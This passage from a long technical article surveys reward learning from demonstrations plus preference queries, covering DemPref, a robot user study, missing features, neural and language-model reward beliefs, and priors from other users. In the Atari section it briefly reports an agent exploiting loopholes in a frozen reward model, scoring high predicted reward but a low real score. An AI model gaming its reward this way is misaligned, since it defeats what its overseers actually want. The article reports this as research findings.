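The researchers also ran trajectories on a real robot arm carrying a knife near a box that stood in for a cat. When the demonstrations neglected the distance to the cat, the edited prior led to paths that kept the knife well away from it. With the standard prior, the knife passed substantially closer, even after 10 questions. When the demonstrations instead neglected the blade's direction, all the methods produced similar motions. The stored trajectories varied a lot in how the knife pointed, so comparisons that revealed this preference were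 easy to find. Trajectories that stayed clear of both the cat and the stove were less common, which made the tradeoff between them harder to learn.

### The study with 12 people

Twelve people then answered preference queries in the coffee task. The study tested two priors, "uninformed" and "informed", each with and without a prompt. In the prompt, the robot said which feature it was uncertain about and asked the person to focus on it. Each participant completed two tasks in each of the four conditions and answered 10 questions per task.

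The "uninformed" prior was the unedited prior from demonstrations that ignored either the laptop or the bystander, not a uniform belief. The study therefore shows that correcting flawed demonstrations is better than taking them at face value, but not whether flawed or corrected demonstrations are better than none. The simulations don't settle this either, because the paper lists no method that starts without the demonstrations.

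The edited prior and the explanation each improved the learned reward significantly and by about the same amount, and together they helped more than their separate effects would suggest. Explanations also lowered the average workload rating from about 25 to about 17 out of 100, but the choice of prior did not affect it.

The benefit of explanations is surprising because they eventually did harm in simulation. With the uncorrected prior, even perfectly accurate explanations left the learner performing worse than the standard method. Merker and colleagues explain that simulated people who focus on one feature give no information about how to balance it against the others. As the learner becomes surer that the neglected feature has a large weight, the limit on the length of w also shrinks the other weights.

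Real people may behave differently from the simulated ones. Without an explanation, a simulated person weighs every feature correctly, apart from random noise, but a real person may overlook some. An explanation makes a simulated person ignore every feature except the one it names, while real people may still consider the others. One participant said they weren't sure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others, and another liked being the one to balance the features.

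All four conditions also used the true list of neglected features, so the study tested the edit and the explanation assuming a correct diagnosis. A real robot would have to work out which features a person neglected from that person's demonstrations.

### When the diagnosis is wrong

If the method flags a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, it discards good evidence. This happened in the coffee simulations with height above the table. The learner started worse than one with the correct diagnosis and caught up only as answers to its queries replaced the lost evidence. This failure is fairly mild, because the flat prior leads the learner to ask about that feature.

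If the method misses a neglected feature, the learner keeps the false evidence and avoids asking about that feature, as it would without the edit. The most worrying mistake is probably labeling a relevant feature irrelevant, because the edit then creates false confidence that the demonstrations may not have contained. The number of votes offers little protection against this mistake. If only six of the language model's ten votes are for "irrelevant", λ is 60% of its maximum, and the prior is only 29% wider than it would be after a unanimous vote.

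A designer could make λ fall much faster as the vote gets closer, or treat close votes as a reason to ask the person. In the first paper, Merker and colleagues similarly suggest that the robot name the features it is unsure about and ask whether they matter before it requests demonstrations. The second paper suggests updating the diagnosis as answers arrive, but neither paper tries this.

### When a feature is missing

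All these repairs require the feature the person cares about to be on the list. If it isn't, the learner has no weight for it, and lowering β or flattening the prior can't add one.

Suppose the two-feature robot measures only speed, and the person cares only about clearance. The robot asks "Q or R", and the person picks R because it stays farther from obstacles. The robot registers only that they chose the slower trajectory, so with β = 2 its belief that they prefer slow trajectories rises from 50% to 88%. Three such answers raise it to 99.8%. If the robot had asked "P or S", the person would have picked P, and the robot would have concluded that they like speed. The robot can't distinguish these questions, since each compares a fast trajectory with a slow one. If most of its fast trajectories pass close to obstacles, the mistakes add up instead of cancelling out.

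A simulation in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* shows how badly misleading demonstrations can affect reward learning. A robot arm had to learn how much each of 500 simulated people cared about its distance from a bowl, its height above a table and its distance from a ball. Each person gave one demonstration and answered 10 preference queries. The researchers measured regret after each interaction.

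DemPref did well when it had all three features. With one missing, its regret rose as people answered more questions, because it treated answers about the missing feature as evidence about the other two. This result is averaged over separate trials that each left out a different feature. More answers eventually help with a wrong prior if some candidate w is correct, because evidence for it accumulates. When a feature is missing, no candidate is correct, so more answers only make the learner more confident in a wrong one.

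The paper's own method, which learns the reward with neural networks and was given none of the three features, did better than DemPref when DemPref lacked one of them and worse when DemPref had all three. Mehta and Losey found a similar pattern with demonstrations followed by physical corrections. When the robot was given a feature for the goal but none for the laptop or the tilt of the cup, a method that relied on known features interpreted every push as information about the distance to the goal.

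A robot that could detect a missing feature could at least tell when its conclusions are unreliable. Merker and colleagues cite earlier work in which a robot checks how well its candidate rewards explain a person's behaviour, and flags behaviour that none of them explains. DemPref has a weak version of this check, because a shorter w describes someone whose answers look more random. If the answers contradict each other in terms of the known features, the belief shifts towards a shorter w and the learner becomes less confident. But if the answers are consistently misleading, as with the robot whose fast trajectories all pass close to obstacles, they look like those of a reliable person who wants the robot to go slowly.

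## Does the method extend to neural network rewards and language models?

A neural network can learn a reward from raw positions, speeds or camera images, so nobody has to list the right features in advance. Bayes' rule still applies, but the belief over rewards becomes much harder to store and sample. Researchers have separately built most of the parts of a neural DemPref, but no published system seems to combine them by forming a belief over neural rewards from demonstrations and then using it to choose preference queries. Language-model developers also use demonstrations before preferences, but the demonstrations influence the queries in a different way.

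### What goes wrong with a neural network

A linear reward with three features has three weights, while a small network with 17 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units has 5,377 parameters, written θ. Even a Gaussian belief over them needs a covariance matrix with 29 million entries. Metropolis-Hastings is also impractical, because in so many dimensions almost any large random step makes the network fit the data worse, and small steps take too long to explore the alternatives.

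Different parameters can also give exactly the same reward. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes θ but not the output, and two layers of 64 units have more than 10¹⁷⁸ such reorderings. Averaging two equivalent settings usually gives a network with a different reward, so the learner can't summarize its belief by averaging parameters. The alignment score is also no longer meaningful, since two identical rewards can have very different θ. Information gain still works because it depends only on the answers each sampled network predicts.

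A few demonstrations also constrain a network much less than they constrain three weights. With a linear reward, a trajectory that keeps well clear of one box is evidence about every box, but a flexible reward can explain the same trajectory by assigning high value only to the places it passes through. The grid worlds in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) show the effect, because each of their 64 squares has its own reward. Five demonstrations of five steps cover at most 25 squares. Under the belief inferred from those demonstrations, the truly best policy had an expected score of only 64, compared with 112 for the policy chosen using that belief. The truly best policy crossed squares the demonstrator never visited, and under the belief those squares might be bad.

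More demonstrations would help with unvisited squares, but Bajgar and colleagues note that several rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well no matter how many demonstrations there are.

### A belief in 200 dimensions

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, shrink the problem by letting the parameters vary in only 200 directions. Their method, PreferenceEKF, describes each candidate network by 200 coordinates z:

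θ = Az + θ*

Here θ* is a reference setting of the parameters, and the columns of A are the allowed directions. The covariance matrix for z has 40,000 entries instead of 29 million. The method works as follows:

1. The learner fits the network to eight answered preference queries by gradient descent, a long series of small adjustments, and saves 200 of the settings it passes through.
2. It extracts 200 directions from the saved settings to form A, and uses the final setting as θ*.
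3. It starts with a Gaussian belief over z, centred on zero.
4. It draws 100 values of z, turns each into a network, and uses them to find the query with the highest information gain in a pool of 150,000.
5. It updates the Gaussian with the person's answer and returns to step 4.

The update in step 5 is an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. The measurement here is the person's answer, which counts as 1 for trajectory A and 0 for B:

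new mean = old mean + K × (answer − predicted probability of A)

The gain K is large in directions where the belief is uncertain and where a change would alter the prediction. The filter keeps the belief Gaussian by approximating the Boltzmann formula with a straight line near the current mean. Each update needs only the latest answer, so later updates take no longer than early ones.

The filter also assumes that every answer is equally noisy, with a variance of 0.07. The variance of a real yes/no answer is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a yes. This is 0.25 when both answers are equally likely and 0.07 when one has a probability of about 92%. The filter therefore updates too strongly on answers that could easily have been different. Zhou and Biyik found that their results were sensitive to this and the other noise settings.

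The tests of PreferenceEKF covered 12 tasks involving simulated walking robots, a robot hand that twirls a pen, and mazes. A simulated person answered 60 queries and got roughly 5 to 15% of them wrong. PreferenceEKF's predictions of held-out answers improved significantly faster than those of three standard methods, including an ensemble of five separately trained networks. It did about as well as a method that samples only the last layer of the network, but took 12 minutes instead of 13 hours.

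Choosing queries by information gain helped PreferenceEKF surprisingly little, though. It scored only 0.01 higher than with random queries (p = 0.077) on the measure of how quickly predictions improved, while the ensemble gained 0.12. When the answers came from real crowd workers, no method predicted them well, and none benefited from choosing its queries. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the workers wanted different things, which a single-peaked Gaussian cannot represent.

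If random questions do nearly as well as chosen ones, a demonstration can't help much by improving the choice of questions, although it would still be useful as evidence about the reward.

The 200 directions also rule out some rewards completely, which DemPref's prior never does. If no combination of them gives a network that penalizes passing close to a person, the learner can't learn that penalty from any number of answers. Directions taken from eight answers could easily have such a gap. Random directions require no starting data. They worked less well in small subspaces but as well or better in larger ones, and PreferenceEKF still did better than the other methods when it used them without any starting answers.

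Zhou and Biyik also applied the method to camera images, but there they kept most of the network fixed and started from 150 answers. They are unsure whether the method would work for reward models as large as today's language models.

### Starting from demonstrations instead

To replace the eight starting answers with demonstrations, the learner needs a probability for each demonstration under each network:

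P(ξ | θ) = exp(β R_θ(ξ)) / Z(θ)

Leaving out Z(θ) would be much worse than leaving out Z(w), because the network could make the demonstration look more and more probable just by raising the reward of everything. Centring the features wouldn't prevent this, because a network's features change as it learns.

The learner could instead sum over a list of stored trajectories, as INQUIRE does. PreferenceEKF already stores trajectories, but its Kalman filter would need changing. With 1,000 equally likely trajectories, the predicted probability of the demonstration is 0.001, and the slope of the filter's straight-line approximation is about 250 times smaller than for a balanced comparison. With a noise variance of 0.07, the demonstration would then hardly change the belief.

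Another option is to turn each demonstration into comparisons in which it is preferred to other trajectories. These fit the existing update, but they count the same evidence more than once. In the two-feature example, if the learner treats a demonstration of Q as three separate answers, preferring Q to P, to R and to S, the probabilities of speed and closeness rise to 0.491 each, compared with 0.440 in the exact calculation. The learner then holds the same belief as it would after two demonstrations. With hundreds of alternatives the overconfidence would be far greater, unless the designer gave each comparison a much lower β.

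Bajgar and colleagues avoid the sum over trajectories by returning to Ramachandran and Amir's model, which gives a probability to each action rather than to the whole trajectory. The normalising constant then sums over only the actions available in one state. However, this model requires finding Q*, the total future reward after each action, for every candidate reward.

Their method, QVIRL, gets around this by putting the belief on Q* itself. A network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the Q* of each action in each state, and a measure of how strongly different values move together. The reward then follows in one step:

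R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ × (expected value of the best Q* in the next state)

where γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the network so that the demonstrated actions become likely while the resulting rewards stay close to a prior.

In 100 random grid worlds, QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time, compared with 52% for AVRIL, an earlier neural method from *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021). AVRIL is overconfident about the reward because it keeps only a single estimate of Q*. QVIRL was also the first Bayesian method of this kind to learn from raw images. With 20 demonstrations each, it averaged 19.7 points in the Atari game Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for a strong imitation method that doesn't estimate a distribution over rewards.

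QVIRL can choose the states from which to request further demonstrations, but Bajgar and colleagues do not use it to choose preference queries. This looks feasible because QVIRL's posterior over each reward is approximately Gaussian. The posterior over the difference in total reward between two trajectories would be too, and the learner could use it to calculate a query's information gain. Training would have to include states from the trajectories being compared, because the posterior is unreliable at states left out of training. Each answer would also require more training, whereas PreferenceEKF needs only a quick update.

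### Demonstrations and preferences in Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined demonstrations and preferences with neural networks a year before DemPref. They trained a system to play nine Atari games without seeing the score. The system first learned to imitate an expert's play. A person, or in most experiments a simulated one, then compared pairs of 1.7-second clips of its play. A reward network learned from these comparisons, the system trained on the predicted reward, and the cycle repeated with new clips.

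About 1,000 of the full schedule's 6,800 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Demonstrations helped greatly in four games, including Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the system made no progress from preferences alone. In Q*bert, demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons did better than 6,800 comparisons without demonstrations. Demonstrations made no significant difference in most of the other games and lowered performance in Enduro, where the expert played rather poorly.

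Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given performance. They measure that time by the number of comparisons, which leaves out the time the expert spends demonstrating. The four demonstrations of one game, Beamrider, total about 45 minutes of play. If a comparison takes five seconds, avoiding 3,400 of them saves almost five hours, so demonstrations would be well worth the time in any game where they do halve the number of comparisons.

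Using a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single game, improved performance significantly, and using half worked about as well as using all of them. Palan and colleagues similarly found that the first demonstration helped the most.

The Atari system lacks a belief over rewards to direct its queries. Its reward network gives a single estimate, and the system picks clips at random. Ibarz and colleagues wanted to pick clips where the reward model was uncertain, but estimating uncertainty with an ensemble slowed the system down and did no better than random choice.

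The demonstrations still influence the questions, because they determine which clips are available to compare. A system that has learned to imitate an expert produces clips of reasonably competent play. Without demonstrations, a system that makes no progress in Montezuma's Revenge can only offer the person pairs of clips that show no progress.

In some experiments, the demonstrations also trained the reward network directly. The software paired clips of the system's early play with clips from the demonstrations and marked the demonstration as preferred, which added two automatic comparisons for each one the person made. This helped in the three games that require the most exploration but hurt in Breakout, where the expert never used the best tactic, tunnelling behind the wall of bricks.

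The Atari results also suggest that a neural DemPref should keep asking questions during training. Palan and colleagues' robot asks all its questions first and then trains on the final reward. When Ibarz and colleagues froze a finished reward network and trained a new system on it, performance in three games was much worse than before, because the system found loopholes that earned a high predicted reward but a low real score. Asking questions during training lets the person mark such behaviour down as soon as it appears.

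### Imitation before preferences in language models

Language-model training usually follows the same order. As *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) describes, developers first fine-tune a model to imitate responses written by experts, who may be people or other AI systems. They then collect comparisons between responses, train a reward model on those comparisons, and use reinforcement learning to train the language model to score well on the reward model.

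In the usual recipe for language models, the demonstrations shape the model that generates the responses people compare, but they are never used as evidence about the reward. BRIDGE also limits its comparisons to behaviour close to an imitation policy, but it sets an explicit radius.

Because of this difference, the reward model can miss preferences that the demonstrations show. Suppose all the demonstrations are polite, so the fine-tuned model always responds politely. Both responses in every comparison are then polite, and the answers give no evidence about whether politeness matters. In DemPref, the demonstrations would have raised the probability that politeness has a positive weight. In language-model training, the reward model may never learn this, and something else has to keep the language model polite during reinforcement learning.

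That something is usually a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. Training maximizes

expected reward − κ × KL(π, π₀)

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before reinforcement learning, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two give every response the same probability and grows as they differ. The strength of the penalty is often written β, but it works in the opposite direction to the rationality coefficient, so κ is clearer here.

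Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible model under this objective is

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/κ) / Z

for each response x with reward r(x). This has the form of Bayes' rule, with π₀ as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out again, rewrites the objective as a constant minus κ × KL(π, π*). That is largest when π equals π*.

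For example, suppose π₀ gives a detailed response 80% of the time and a short one 20%, and the short one's reward is 1 higher. The short response's probability rises to 40% with κ = 1 and to 93% with κ = 0.25. Without the penalty, the best model would give only the short response, and Korbak and colleagues argue that the prior prevents this collapse onto a single response.

If π₀ comes from imitating demonstrations, then the demonstrations really do supply a prior here. It makes some responses more likely without excluding the others, and the designer can set how much it counts. But it is a prior over responses, not over rewards:

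| | DemPref | Language model with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The belief covers | reward weights | responses |
| What updates it | the person's answers | a reward function that training takes as given |
| A 50–50 split means | the learner doesn't know which reward is right | the model gives each response half the time |
| Its use | choosing the next question | producing responses |

A model may give two responses equally often because both are fine or because its demonstrators disagreed. The split doesn't measure uncertainty about the reward, so the learner can't use it to calculate a query's information gain about the reward. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that they take the reward model as given, and that a reward model is only a proxy for what people want.

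### Getting a reward out of language-model demonstrations

The formula for π* also works backwards. If a model is the best possible one for some unknown reward, then

r(x) = κ log [π*(x) / π₀(x)] + κ log Z

*Self-Rewarding PPO* uses a reward of this form, with the original pretrained model as π₀ and the fine-tuned model as π*. Responses that became more likely when the model learned from demonstrations get a higher reward. The unknown Z is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when comparing two of them. If fine-tuning made one response four times as likely and another twice as likely, the first response's reward is 0.69 higher when κ = 1, and a Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts that people would pick it 67% of the time.

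This comes close to what a demonstration-based prior needs, but it is a single reward with no measure of uncertainty. The same is true of PARED, the method in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026), although its reward is much simpler. PARED measures eight features of each response, including helpfulness, harmlessness, length and topic. It then learns which of these features, their squares and their pairwise products distinguish demonstrations from the model's own responses. This takes 44 coefficients and a constant, few enough that ordinary methods could sample from a posterior over them.

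Imitation alone, using 4,000 demonstrations written by another AI model, produced a model that beat the original in 79% of non-tied comparisons. Further training on PARED's reward raised this to 86%. The demonstrations therefore contained useful information about the reward that the model hadn't learned through imitation.

The reward that Wiliński and colleagues learned separated demonstrations from model responses well, but when they used it to pick the best of 16 responses from one model, the choice beat a random one only 58% of the time. They suspect that the 16 responses were too similar. This weaker result matters more for preference queries, because both options in a query usually come from the same model. A prior from demonstrations might therefore do little to predict the answers.

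### Beliefs over language-model rewards

Several recent methods keep a belief over the reward but build it from preferences. A reward network usually ends in a linear layer, so its output is a weighted sum of features that the earlier layers compute. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) uses this to apply classical rules for designing experiments to the last layer alone, and gets better results from the same number of comparisons. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) selects pairs of responses by the reward model's uncertainty. It consistently outperformed the standard method, though exploring uncertain pairs helped less as the reward model became accurate. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) infers a distribution over the reward from a few examples, without retraining the model.

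A demonstration-based prior seems most practical for the last layer of the network. If the earlier layers stay fixed, the reward is linear in the last layer's weights, and the learner can treat each demonstrated response as chosen over other sampled responses to the same prompt. Centring the features on those samples would also help. The last layer may have thousands of weights, so the learner would probably need a Gaussian approximation. The fixed features would still have to capture what the person cares about.

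*RewardUQ* (2026) compared common ways of measuring a reward model's uncertainty and found that model size and initialization had the largest effects on accuracy and calibration. One method it tested trains an ensemble with a penalty for moving away from the starting weights, which amounts to a Gaussian prior centred on those weights. Fine-tuning on demonstrations before training the reward model could therefore influence the belief about the reward indirectly, by changing the features the reward model starts with.

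### Priors from other people

A learner can also get a prior from other users, without asking the new user for a demonstration. *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Pep. Each task in its tests has 20 to 30 criteria for a response, such as a casual tone or formal definitions, but each user cares about only two to four. Pep learns from complete profiles of earlier users which preferences tend to occur together. For instance, someone who rejects a conversational tone probably wants formal definitions. Pep then asks a new user about five criteria, usually chosen by information gain or by its uncertainty about each, and predicts the rest.

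The users were simulated, and the score measured how well a language model's final response suited them, from 0% for a generic response to 100% for one based on their full profile. Pep averaged 80.8%, compared with 68.5% for a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions. Bose and colleagues report that Pep needed three to five times fewer interactions. The ratio varied by subject, from 2.5 in mathematics to more than 15 in social and commonsense reasoning, where the other model did not do as well after 15 questions as Pep did after one.

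That comparison makes the saving look larger than it is, because the reinforcement-learning system was a weak baseline. Assuming that every user has the population's average preferences, and asking nothing, scored about 75.5%. Pep's five questions added only about 5 percentage points to that. Choosing the questions adaptively needed about one fewer question than asking at random. Without the learned correlations, extra questions improved the score very slowly, so the prior contributed much more than the choice of questions.

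These savings are hard to compare with the 10 to 25 queries that a demonstration saved in DemPref's simulations. Pep's users rate a criterion from 1 to 5 or state no preference, so one answer carries up to 2.6 bits, while DemPref's binary answers carry at most 1. Pep also needs complete profiles from many earlier users, which a household robot learning a new task won't have.

### Priors from language models

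A language model can supply a prior when there are no earlier users. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) uses one to estimate how a person would trade one thing off against another, such as how much they would pay for an improvement, and converts these estimates into a prior over the coefficients of a choice model. On all seven datasets, this prior gave more accurate first predictions than an uninformed one. It was as useful as data from about 6 to 40 surveyed users, mostly because of the language model's knowledge of the task rather than of the individual.

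The language model's stated uncertainty was far too narrow, so the method sets the width of the prior without it. Using the stated uncertainty would have caused the same problem as overconfident demonstrations. Merker and colleagues give their language model a smaller role, using it only to judge which features are irrelevant.

A designer can combine these sources. DemPref's starting belief doesn't have to be uniform, so it could come from other users or a language model, and a demonstration could then update it. In the two-feature example, a demonstration of Q left speed and closeness at 44% each. Suppose data from other users show that 60% of people want speed, 30% want clearance, and 5% each want slowness and closeness. With that starting belief, the same demonstration gives speed a probability of 86%, and the value of the question "P or S" falls from 0.473 bits to 0.16. But for the rare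 person who wants the robot to pass close, the probability of the right answer drops from 44% to 7%, and "P or S", the question that would reveal this preference, now appears much less useful.
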